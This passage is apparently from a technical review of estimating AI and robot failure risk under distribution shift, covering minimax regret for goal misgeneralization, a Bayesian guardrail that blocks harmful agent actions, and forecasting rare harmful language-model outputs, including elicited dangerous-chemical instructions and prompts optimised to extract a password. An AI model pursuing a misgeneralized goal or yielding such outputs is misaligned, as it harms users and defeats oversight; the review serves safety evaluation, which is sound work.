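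Suppose the developer lists 1,000 kinds of crossing and the robot always fails at one of them and never at the others. Its risk under the uniform distribution is 0.001, but with a γ of 1, its risk in use could be as high as about 0.22. To allow for a city where every crossing is the kind it fails at, γ would have to be ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The developer no longer has to estimate frequencies, but her list determines the weights. If she split dead signals into ten kinds according to weather and time of day, their total weight would be about ten times as large.

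*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes an approach in which the developer sets an acceptable loss instead of choosing a budget in advance. She requires that any excess over this loss grow at most in proportion to the distance between U and the assumed distribution. The constant of proportionality is called the fragility. She could report it to each city, which would then estimate how far its own streets are from her assumptions. According to the paper, existing bounds for robust training cover either no shift or the worst shift in the set. The paper derives bounds that depend on the shift that actually occurs.

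### Worst cases within sampled conditions

A guarantee can also use worst-case reasoning for one source of uncertainty and sampling for another. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) does this for a simulated drone that has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, in winds of varying strength and direction. Each wind condition fixes the probabilities with which the drone drifts off course. The developer doesn't know these probabilities, so she calculates an interval for each one from sample flights alone. She then works out how often the policy would succeed if every probability took the least favourable value in its interval.

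Schnitzer and colleagues repeated this for 300 wind conditions that they had not used in training. The drone's success rate was at least 0.71 in all of them. At 99% confidence, the chance that a new wind condition brings the success rate below 0.71 is at most 0.027. In a check on 1,000 new conditions, the rate fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of them. The clean-record formula would have given a lower limit, 0.015, if they had known each success rate exactly, but they had to estimate the rates from flights.

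Their method also lets the developer discard the worst conditions as unlikely outliers. If she leaves out the ten worst, she may be able to promise a higher success rate, but the limit on the chance of falling short of it rises from 0.027 to 0.075. Discarding them is dangerous if the frequencies may change, because all ten could be storms and the drone may later work somewhere stormy. Even with all 300 conditions included, the formula for a capped ratio would raise that limit from 0.027 to 0.27 if some conditions could become ten times as common.

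*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) gives two kinds of safety guarantee, depending on the starting state. From some states, the system is certain to stay safe forever, and finding these states requires no samples of the disturbances. From certain other states, a guarantee based on samples gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)^K that the system stays safe forever, where the method calculates K from the data. If ε is 0.001 and K is 50, this probability is at least 0.95. If disturbances of a familiar kind become more frequent, the certain guarantee still holds, but the sample-based one may not.

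Updating a policy also causes a distribution shift, because the new policy gets into different situations. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), an error threshold calibrated on runs of one policy is valid only for that policy. The method adds an offset to the threshold that bounds how much the error can increase when the policy changes. This shift is easier to bound than a change in the city, because the developer can compare the old and new policies.

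A policy can sometimes best protect against a shift by choosing at random instead of committing to one treatment. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) considers a policy that chooses between two treatments for each person, when outcomes in deployment may differ from those in the data by up to a given Wasserstein distance. In the worst case, committing to one treatment lowers the expected outcome by the full distance, while choosing at random lowers it by half as much. Training for the worst case is therefore equivalent to giving the policy a bonus of half the distance each time it abstains by choosing at random.

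### All distributions at once

The largest possible set contains every distribution, including those with all their weight on one environment, so the worst-case risk is the loss in the worst environment. Nobody has to judge how often each environment occurs. But Loukas and colleagues point out that a learner generally can't minimise this loss from examples unless it sees every possible input with its correct answer.

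The worst-case loss is also a poor way to compare policies. At some crossing, a lorry may swerve off the road and hit the robot whatever the robot does. Every policy has a loss of 1 there, so a robot that handles dead signals well has the same worst-case loss as one that ignores them. A policy's regret in an environment is its loss minus the loss of the best possible policy for that environment, so the regret is zero when the lorry swerves. If the best possible policy would fail at one dead signal in 1,000, the delivery robot's regret at dead signals is 0.499. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret over all environments as small as possible.

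Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply this to goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues a wrong goal. In one of their games, which resembles the cheese maze of Langosco and colleagues, a mouse may learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually is instead of to the cheese. They call an environment "distinguishing" if a policy that pursues the wrong goal can do substantially worse there than the best policy. Their returns range from 0 to 1, and they assume that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. They prove that a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can meet this standard if the share of distinguishing environments in training is at most ε. That policy can do far worse than the best one in use, where distinguishing environments may be common.

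They also prove that minimax regret rules this out. In their basic setting, the policy can see which environment it is in, so an ideal policy could act optimally in each one and have no regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of this ideal, its regret is at most ε in every environment, so its average regret is at most ε under every distribution. If a policy can't tell some environments apart, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount. This would matter for a delivery robot whose camera can't distinguish a dead signal from a working one.

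The theorem assumes that training gets close to the smallest possible maximum regret, which tests on sampled environments can't confirm. In practice, researchers use a second program, the adversary, to find environments where the policy has high regret and train the policy on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared several adversaries with standard training, which uses environments as they are sampled. In their three maze games, distinguishing mazes made up between one in 100,000 and one in ten of the mazes available for training, and nearly all of the test mazes.

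Standard training needed about 10% distinguishing mazes to produce the right goal in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, one of the two that needed 10%, all the methods with an adversary succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. The best results came from an adversary that could also edit mazes and that used the exact regret, calculated with a separate program that found the highest possible return in each maze. This method worked well in all three games, even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

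Outside such games, the highest possible return is usually unknown, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried estimating it from the best return the mouse had achieved in a given maze. In a game with keys and chests, this made the editing adversary do worse than standard training. The distinguishing mazes in that game contain few chests, so the mouse rarely gets a high return by chance. The estimate therefore stays too low, and the adversary overlooks these most important mazes.

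The method also requires a reliable reward in distinguishing environments and a way to train in them. An adversary that can only replay mazes drawn from the training distribution cannot use a kind of maze that never appears there. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing mazes, the editing adversary could still succeed, but only in versions where its edits could create such mazes. To train the delivery robot this way, the developer would need a simulator in which the adversary could switch off a traffic signal.

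## Being uncertain about the distribution itself

A worst-case bound is the same whether the worst distribution in the set is likely or far-fetched. A Bayesian statistician would instead give each possible frequency a probability and average the risk over all of them. Suppose the delivery robot is about to start work in a new city. Its developer thinks there is a 90% chance that one signal in 10,000 is dead there, as she first assumed, and a 10% chance that one in 100 is. By the two-class formula, the risk is 0.00015 in the first case and 0.0051 in the second, so her average is

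0.9 × 0.00015 + 0.1 × 0.0051 ≈ 0.00064,

or one failure in about 1,550 crossings. This is more than four times her first estimate, although she still thinks that the first estimate is probably right. The less likely frequency supplies 79% of the total. Each percentage point of probability that she moves to it adds about 0.00005 to the risk, which is a third of the original figure.

### A thousand crossings in one city

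For the next crossing, 0.00064 is all she needs. Over a longer period it can mislead her. If the robot failed at a constant rate of 0.00064, its chance of completing 1,000 crossings without a failure would be about 0.52. Under her actual beliefs, the chance is

0.9 × (1 − 0.00015)^1,000 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0051)^1,000 ≈ 0.78.

Both calculations imply an average of 0.64 failures in 1,000 crossings. Under her beliefs, however, the failures share a cause, because the robot makes all its crossings in the same city. She should expect 0.15 failures if the signals there are reliable and about five if they are not. For a fleet that makes 5,000 crossings a day, the average is about 1,180 failures a year, but the actual number would be either about 270 or about 9,300.

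A failure is also evidence about which frequency applies in the city. If the robot fails on its first crossing, the probability that the higher frequency applies rises from 10% to 79%, and the risk of failure on the second crossing rises to about 1 in 250.

The survival chance is higher under uncertainty because (1 − q)^t, the chance of t runs without a failure when the risk is q, falls steeply at first as q rises and then levels off. A city with below-average risk therefore gains more survival per unit of difference in q than a city with above-average risk loses. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of the values on a curve that bends upwards is at least the curve's value at the average.

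Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, used this inequality to find what an engineer can conclude when she knows only the average risk, q̄:

(1 − q̄)^t ≤ Pr(no failure in t runs) ≤ 1 − q̄.

The chance of survival is lowest when the risk is certain to equal q̄, and highest when the system either fails every time, with probability q̄, or never fails. For the robot, these limits are 0.52 and 0.9994. An engineer who treats the average as the true risk will therefore either get the chance of survival right or underestimate it, possibly by a lot. A system whose risk is known to be 1 in 10,000 per demand has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. A system whose average risk is 100 times higher, at 1 in 100, has a chance close to 99% if it almost certainly never fails but may fail every time.

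### When uncertainty helps

Strigini and Wright call such effects "the paradoxical advantages of uncertainty". The effects depend on several conditions, the first of which is that the average risk stays the same, but the developer's doubts raised it. When she was sure that one signal in 10,000 was dead, the robot had an 86% chance of completing 1,000 crossings. Her doubts reduced that to 78%, a smaller drop than the new average alone would suggest.

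The advantage also exists only when a single failure is decisive, for example because it would destroy the system or end its use. If the fleet keeps operating after each failure and the council counts failures, the expected number is t·q̄, regardless of how uncertain the risk is. The unknown risk must also stay fixed over the period. If the frequency of dead signals changed at random before every crossing, the failures would be independent and the chance of 1,000 crossings without a failure would be 0.52 again.

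Finally, the lower limit is reliable for a system with one unknown risk but can fail for one with several. Suppose the robot has a camera and a radar, and a vehicle hits it only if both sensors miss the vehicle. There is a 10% chance that the city is foggy, in which case each sensor independently misses a vehicle at one crossing in ten; otherwise neither ever misses one. Each sensor's average failure rate is then 1%, and an engineer who multiplies the two averages gets a risk of 1 in 10,000 per crossing and a 99% chance of surviving 100 crossings. The true chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99^100, or about 94%. Her estimate is too optimistic because fog impairs both sensors at once. Strigini and Wright show that for two such redundant parts, using the averages is guaranteed to give a cautious answer only when the system is too unreliable to be of much use.

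Their result can still change how a regulator should read an expert's opinion. A regulator who agrees with a manufacturer on an average risk may ask for a wide margin of uncertainty around it, intending to be cautious. But with the average fixed, a wider margin raises the predicted chance of an accident-free life. Choosing between systems is harder if the one with the better forecast has a 1% chance of being 50 times more likely to cause an accident than the target allows. Strigini and Wright expect many people to reject such a system, partly because they would regret choosing it if it turned out badly, but leave open whether they would be right to reject it.

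The regulator can often avoid the choice by gathering evidence. If the robot completes 1,000 crossings without a failure, the probability of the higher frequency drops from 10% to less than 0.1%. Checking 500 signals and finding none dead would have the same effect without putting anyone at risk. Because power cuts come in clusters, the checks would have to span many months.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

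The developer could calculate an average because she had a second frequency in mind. Often nobody can name the alternative, and can say only that the reasoning behind an estimate may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with this case. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A risk report then provides only P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true, whereas the reader wants

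P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

The robot's average is an instance of this formula in which A is the claim that one signal in 10,000 is dead, P(not A) is 0.1, and P(X | not A) is 0.0051.

In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it is. These two chances multiply to one in a million, so the report's own figure hardly affects the total. A possible flaw like this matters much less when the report's estimate is higher. Adding one in a million to an estimate of 10% makes no practical difference.

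Assuming a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes can enter through the background theory, the model of the particular case or the calculation. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

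Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the world's population is 6.5 billion, the second term must be below 1.5 × 10^−7. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality were flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point to lawyers about a physicist's remark that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the collider was below 10^−40. If there is one chance in a trillion that this reasoning is flawed, and one in a million of a disaster if it is, the result is 10^−18, at least 10^22 times higher than the physicist's figure.

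Nearly everything therefore depends on P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest term to estimate. It may be tiny even when a flaw is likely, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Their main example shows this. The safety case for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, relied on the fact that similar natural collisions have not destroyed stars and planets. After the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected the argument and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original report's limit of two in a billion.

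A reasonable starting value for P(X | not A) is the probability someone would assign from the other evidence alone. Suppose the robot's developer repairs the policy and argues from tests and power-cut records that it will fail once in a million crossings. She allows a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, perhaps because she overlooked a class of situations. If the risk given a flawed argument is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in 91,000, or 11 times her estimate. If it is 1 in 100,000, the total is only 9% above her estimate. She could support the 1 in 100,000 figure with evidence that doesn't rely on the argument, such as 300,000 crossings in the city itself without a failure, which would give a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100,000.

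Ord and colleagues likewise recommend independent arguments for the same conclusion, since all of them would have to be flawed at once. They praise a later safety analysis of the Geneva collider for combining the arguments that any black holes would decay, that if they didn't decay they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if they could lose it, old stars would not have survived as long as they have.

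Ord and colleagues consider whether their formula forbids every action that somebody can imagine ending in disaster. They answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also accept that some very small probabilities are trustworthy, such as those in lotteries. The formula always holds because it is a theorem of probability, but it gives a higher estimate only when someone has a reason to assign a substantial value to the second term.

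### Where the ten percent comes from

The developer simply chose 10% as the probability of frequent dead signals. She might try to replace it with a count from similar places. Strigini and Wright describe engineers doing this when they estimate a new system's failure rate from a "reference" population of similar systems. But the new system usually differs from the others in some way, and it is often unclear how much the difference should matter.

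Suppose the developer has records from 40 cities, and in two of them one signal in 100 is dead. This suggests a 5% probability that the new city has dead signals that often, and an average risk of 0.0004. Ten of the 40 cities have an old power grid, like the new city. The developer also has records, collected by a different company, from other cities with old grids, and 30% of those cities have frequent dead signals. With a probability of 30%, the average risk is 0.0016. A council that accepts at most one failure in 1,000 would approve the robot based on the first estimate and reject it based on the second.

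This is the reference class problem. The new city belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, and probability theory does not determine which group to use. A narrower group resembles the city more closely but contains fewer cases, so its frequency is less certain. The developer could also average over the groups, but she would then need a probability for each group, and the same question would arise.

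Defenders of a single probability can reply that a developer has to decide somehow. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with those of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. Evidence can also make the starting point unimportant. If somebody checks 500 signals over a year and finds none dead, the average risk becomes 0.00015 for a developer who started at 5% and 0.00016 for one who started at 30%. This works only if the true frequency is among those they considered.

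Others prefer to keep the whole range from 5% to 30%. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, trace this approach to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who introduced the term "credal set" for a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Peter Walley later built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. The set of all distributions within a cap on the frequency ratio is one example, but a credal set can also come from disagreement between records or experts.

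The developer would then report a risk between 0.0004 and 0.0016. To choose between actions, she would usually compare their worst expected results. Suppose the robot can use a footbridge instead of the crossing, and that it fails there once in 1,000 runs regardless of the signals. If she assumed a single probability of 10%, she would send it across the street, at a risk of 0.00064. If she used the range, whose ends she would still have to choose, she would send it over the footbridge, because its risk of 0.001 is lower than the crossing's worst case of 0.0016. That is the safer choice if 30% is the right figure, but if 5% is right, the footbridge is two and a half times as risky as the crossing.

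### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

A developer can also let the data determine which hypotheses to guard against. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2024) proposes this for a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system is about to take and blocks it if harm is too likely. The paper compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote can be wrong because that member may be outvoted. The highest harm probability that any member gives can't be an underestimate, but it may come from a member whose theory the data have all but ruled out.

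Their method therefore assigns each hypothesis a prior probability and updates it on the data by Bayes' rule to get a posterior probability. It keeps a hypothesis only if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that hypothesis and all more probable ones. The bound is the highest harm probability among the remaining hypotheses. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the data are not independent.

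The proof uses the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior, which does not rise on average as data arrive. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that no one can expect to profit from holding. The probability that the price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, since otherwise a buyer who sold at that point would make money on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior, and the method never discards it.

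For the robot, the lower frequency has a prior probability of 0.9 and the higher one has 0.1. The developer doesn't know which frequency is true, so she uses the smaller prior to set α. With δ = 0.05, α must be just below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Before the first crossing, both frequencies are still possible, and her bound on the risk is 0.0051, about eight times the average risk weighted by the priors. After just over 300 crossings without a dead signal, the method discards the higher frequency and the bound drops to 0.00015.

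However, the method requires the correct hypothesis to be on the list. If one signal in 20 is dead, the robot's risk is 0.025, and neither of her hypotheses gives a figure close to that. A longer list is less likely to omit the correct hypothesis, but it lowers the prior probability of each one, so the method has to keep more of them. The method also requires a way to specify harm and enough computing power to approximate the posteriors, and Bengio and colleagues list both among the unsolved problems.

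A small simulation tested the guardrail. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with random rewards, and a reward above a certain threshold counts as an explosion and ends the episode. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over the hypotheses, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment shows how much reward the agent can lose to caution, but it gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious bound to an average when the true hypothesis is among the 1,024.

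### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

No list of hypotheses is likely to contain a complete and correct description of a city. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators, uses hypotheses that leave most of the world unspecified. Such a hypothesis, or "law", might state that at most one signal in 100 is dead on average, without specifying which ones or when. It is true as long as the city stays within that limit. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain that the agent averages over possibilities when there are grounds for assigning them probabilities, and assumes the worst case when there are none, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

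Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a self-driving car. Physical laws and common habits partly determine how other cars move, but unknown objects can also come within range of its sensors, and how often they do may change from day to day and place to place. In their framework, a model M assigns to each action a a convex set M(a) of distributions over outcomes. The value of the action is its worst expected reward,

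f(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[reward].

An opponent may choose a different distribution from the set on every round, in response to everything the agent has done. The agent's regret over T rounds is T times the value of the best action, minus its expected total reward against the worst such opponent.

Suppose the robot's reward is 1 for a run without a failure and 0 otherwise. Under the law that at most one signal in 100 is dead, its risk on the street may be as high as 0.0051, so the footbridge, with a risk of 0.001, is the better action. An agent with low regret will then fail in not much more than one run in 1,000 in the long term. If it is also true that at most one signal in 1,000 is dead, and that law is on the list, the street's worst-case risk is 0.0006 and the agent has to do about that well. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every law on the list must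 do about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees. The method is less pessimistic than its worst-case rule suggests, because the agent learns which laws hold.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) introduced this kind of problem and proved that, for certain families of laws, regret need not grow faster than about √T. Appel and Kosoy tightened that bound so that it grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with the number of dimensions of the family. For a setting in which actions change the state of the environment, they also improved the earlier bound from T^(2/3) to about √T. Neither result came with an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak have since found one that runs in polynomial time when the laws are linear equations and the actions and outcomes lie in balls. They also proved that several slight generalisations are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for those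 very probably do not exist. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for simple problems in which actions have no lasting effects. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. This is encouraging, although the agent was designed to improve the worst case.

It is less clear how far such guarantees extend beyond the listed hypotheses. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that has a good and a bad action, and whose hypotheses all say that observations are independent from one round to the next. The agent takes the bad action as long as two observations strictly alternate, then switches permanently to the good one when the pattern breaks. Since a long alternation is extremely unlikely under every listed hypothesis,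 this policy has low regret under all of them. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, the agent takes the bad action forever. The guarantee does not cover this environment, where a situation that is rare under every listed hypothesis is common.

Replacing the hypotheses with laws does not always remove this fault. An opponent who can make the observations alternate could usually do more damage by producing the most harmful observation each time. The worst case under each law is therefore a different sequence from the alternating one, and the policy's mistake during the alternation hardly counts. A law that captures part of the real pattern can help, because the opponent then gains little by deviating from the pattern and does the most damage by exploiting the mistake. The essay considers the theory an improvement on classical learning theory but calls the general guarantees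 "pretty weak" so far, since nobody knows how detailed the laws would have to be.

One remedy would be to add laws that limit how much harm unexplained events can do on average, but the author could not find a workable version. A limit over a fixed number of rounds fails if the environment has longer and longer stretches of bad luck, and a limit over the agent's whole lifetime can take much of that lifetime to test.

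## Estimating and searching for failures that tests do not show

Whether a developer averages over possible frequencies or prepares for the worst one, she needs the policy's failure rate in the rare situation. The delivery robot's developer doesn't know this rate for crossings with dead signals, because her tests very probably included none. She could measure it by switching off signals on a closed road. If she doesn't know which situations the robot fails in, she has to search for them. In both cases most of her tests take place in difficult situations, so the share of failed tests doesn't estimate the risk on any real street unless she corrects for how she chose the tests.

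### Sampling where the failures are

The standard correction is importance sampling. The developer draws test environments from a distribution Q that she designs to be rich in failures. She then gives each failure a weight, which is the probability of its environment under the assumed distribution D divided by its probability under Q. Let X_t be the environment in test t, and let C_t be 1 if the policy fails that test and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated risk after n tests is

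R̂ = (1/n) · (W_1·C_1 + … + W_n·C_n), where W_t = D(X_t)/Q(X_t).

If a kind of crossing is 100 times as common under Q as under D, each failure there has a weight of 1/100. The expected value of the estimate is exactly R_D(π), provided that Q gives nonzero probability to every environment possible under D where the policy can fail.

Suppose half of all crossings under Q have dead signals. In 3,000 tests the robot meets about 1,500 dead signals and fails at about 750. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so together they add 750 × 0.0002/3,000 = 0.00005 to the estimate, which equals what dead signals contribute to the risk under D. The developer would have needed about 15 million crossings drawn from D to see as many failures at dead signals.

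The same tests give a poor estimate of the risk at ordinary crossings, which account for the other two thirds of the total. There is an 86% chance that the robot passes all 1,500 of them, and the estimate is then 0.00005, a third of the true risk. Otherwise she usually sees one failure. That failure has a weight of about 2, 10,000 times the weight of a failure at a dead signal, so it raises the estimate to 0.00072, nearly five times the true risk. Hardly any single campaign gives an estimate close to the true risk, although the average over all such campaigns equals it.

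She would not see the problem in her data either. When the robot passes every ordinary crossing, all 750 failures have the same weight, and the standard error she calculates from them is only about 3% of her estimate. If Q leaves out a kind of failure altogether, such as failures at funeral processions, her estimate will exclude those failures however many tests she runs.

According to Hilton, the ideal Q would raise the probability of all failures by roughly the same factor. A search that concentrates on a tiny subset of the failures gives the others enormous weights. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that designing a good Q generally requires the information that importance sampling is supposed to supply, and that the method has to produce many failures, which may be unacceptable if each one does real damage.

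### One set of tests for many cities

In the estimator, D appears only in the numerator of the weight. The developer can therefore estimate the risk in use from the tests she has already run by replacing D(X_t) with U(X_t), the probability of the same environment in use. She can repeat this for any number of cities.

Suppose she has records of 30,000 ordinary crossings with three failures and 100 staged dead signals with 50 failures. Reweighting gives the following estimates.

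| Share of dead signals in use | Estimated risk | Standard error as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00015 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0006 | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0051 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.050 | 10% |

With two classes, the result is the straight line of the two-class formula, with measured failure rates. Weights also work for quantities that vary continuously, such as street brightness or traffic speed, as long as she can say how probable each value is under Q and in use. In this example, she can estimate the risk more precisely for the city with frequent power cuts than for her own assumed distribution, because she has seen 50 failures at dead signals and only three elsewhere.

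Reweighting corrects only for what the developer recorded. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) divides the randomness in a test into the starting condition, which the experimenter chooses, and everything that nobody observes or controls. If drivers in the new city are less patient and the developer's records include no measure of patience, the weights cannot account for the difference. She also cannot reweight a situation that Q excluded, because she has no tests of it.

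### Learning from weaker agents where to look

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a Q for agents whose failures are too rare to collect as examples. One of their agents controls a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing, and the starting condition is the position of its joints. The typical trained agent falls once in 110,000 episodes. Training took up to 300,000 episodes. A random test of that length would produce no falls about 7% of the time and otherwise only a few, which is too few to learn which starting positions are dangerous.

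Their solution was to learn from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often, but often in related ways. They trained a neural network on these earlier failures to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training, then used it to estimate where the finished agent was likely to fail. The overall level of the predictions doesn't need to be right, because testers would choose the same starting conditions even if the network overestimated every failure probability tenfold.

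To find a single failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median over five agents in each setting. One setting is a driving simulator in which any collision with a wall counts as a failure. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed to estimate the true failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

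| Task | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one fall, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the risk, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the risk, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided search was 198 times as efficient as random testing on the median driving agent and 3,100 times as efficient on the median humanoid. Estimating the risk is harder than finding one failure because the tests have to cover every kind of failure in reasonable proportion. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate it. They proved that the estimate is most precise when Q is proportional to the probability of each starting condition times the square root of its failure probability. If one starting condition is 100 times as likely to end in failure as another, the tests should therefore increase its frequency relative to the other tenfold.

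They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so there was no way to rank those 36 against each other. The agent chosen with guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have led to.

Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that the predictor missed no important kind of failure. They could check that accuracy because they had measured the true failure probabilities separately, using five million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones, which the developer of a real robot could not do. They acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure from some starting conditions, a risk estimate based on a limited number of tests will often be too low. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most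 doubles the amount of testing, but this helps only with failures common enough for random tests to find.

The method also requires the finished policy to fail in ways that resemble its earlier failures. Early versions of the CoinRun agent presumably died by running into enemies, so testers using a predictor trained on those deaths would focus on levels full of enemies and have no reason to move the coin. Uesato and colleagues also searched only within the training distribution, which for CoinRun would contain only levels with the coin at the end. Still, any failure that such a search does find is a real failure of the policy, and D affects only how much weight it gets in the risk estimate.

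### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Language models pose a similar problem of scale. A company may test a few thousand queries before release and then receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how a model will behave on many more queries than were tested. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on another attempt. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the behaviour being studied. Even if every test query gets a refusal, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest probabilities indicate what to expect from a larger number of queries.

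Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. They estimate this factor from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The values of −ln Q(n) are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds again gives 3.07 for n = 10,000 and 2.05 for n = 100,000, so one query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability of at least about 4.6%, and one in 100,000 at least about 13%.

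The main tests used requests, written by a language model, for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Two Claude models and their base versions, from before safety training, received these requests. Most forecasts used the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful text, which is quick to compute. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value for the worst query. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, 72% were. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

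These forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and note that queries from a beta test can make the assumption more realistic but cannot account for changes over time. Their curve can still be used if every query in the dangerous tail becomes c times as common, because the worst of n queries in use should then be about as bad as the worst of c·n queries under D. In the example, a tenfold increase raises the forecast for 10,000 queries from 4.6% to 13%. The curve does not cover new kinds of queries.

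An elicitation probability does not depend on how often people send the query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate it by importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make it unsafe, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each answer to correct for the alteration. D matters only when they combine queries. If a share F of queries has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds the threshold is 1 − F^n. With F at 99.99% and 1,000 queries, this chance is about 10%, and it rises to about 63% if the risky queries become ten times as common. A company that stores the risk of each query can redo this calculation whenever its mix of queries changes.

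### When the test set misses a kind of failure

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed the error in Jones and colleagues' method mathematically. They found that the method tends to overestimate the worst case when the tail of the failure distribution has the assumed shape. This is consistent with the original tests, only 34% of which produced underestimates. The method can instead underestimate the worst case if the test set is missing a rare kind of query with a high failure rate.

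Two small examples illustrate this. In one, a program has to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Most layouts have no traps, but 0.15% are full of them. A test set of about 100 layouts has an 86% chance of containing none of the trapped ones, while about 2,000 layouts in deployment have a 95% chance of containing at least one. In the other example, a language model has to keep a password secret, and a few of the prompts it receives are optimised to extract it. In one illustration, the worst prompt's forecast chance of success was about 35%, but its actual chance was about 93%.

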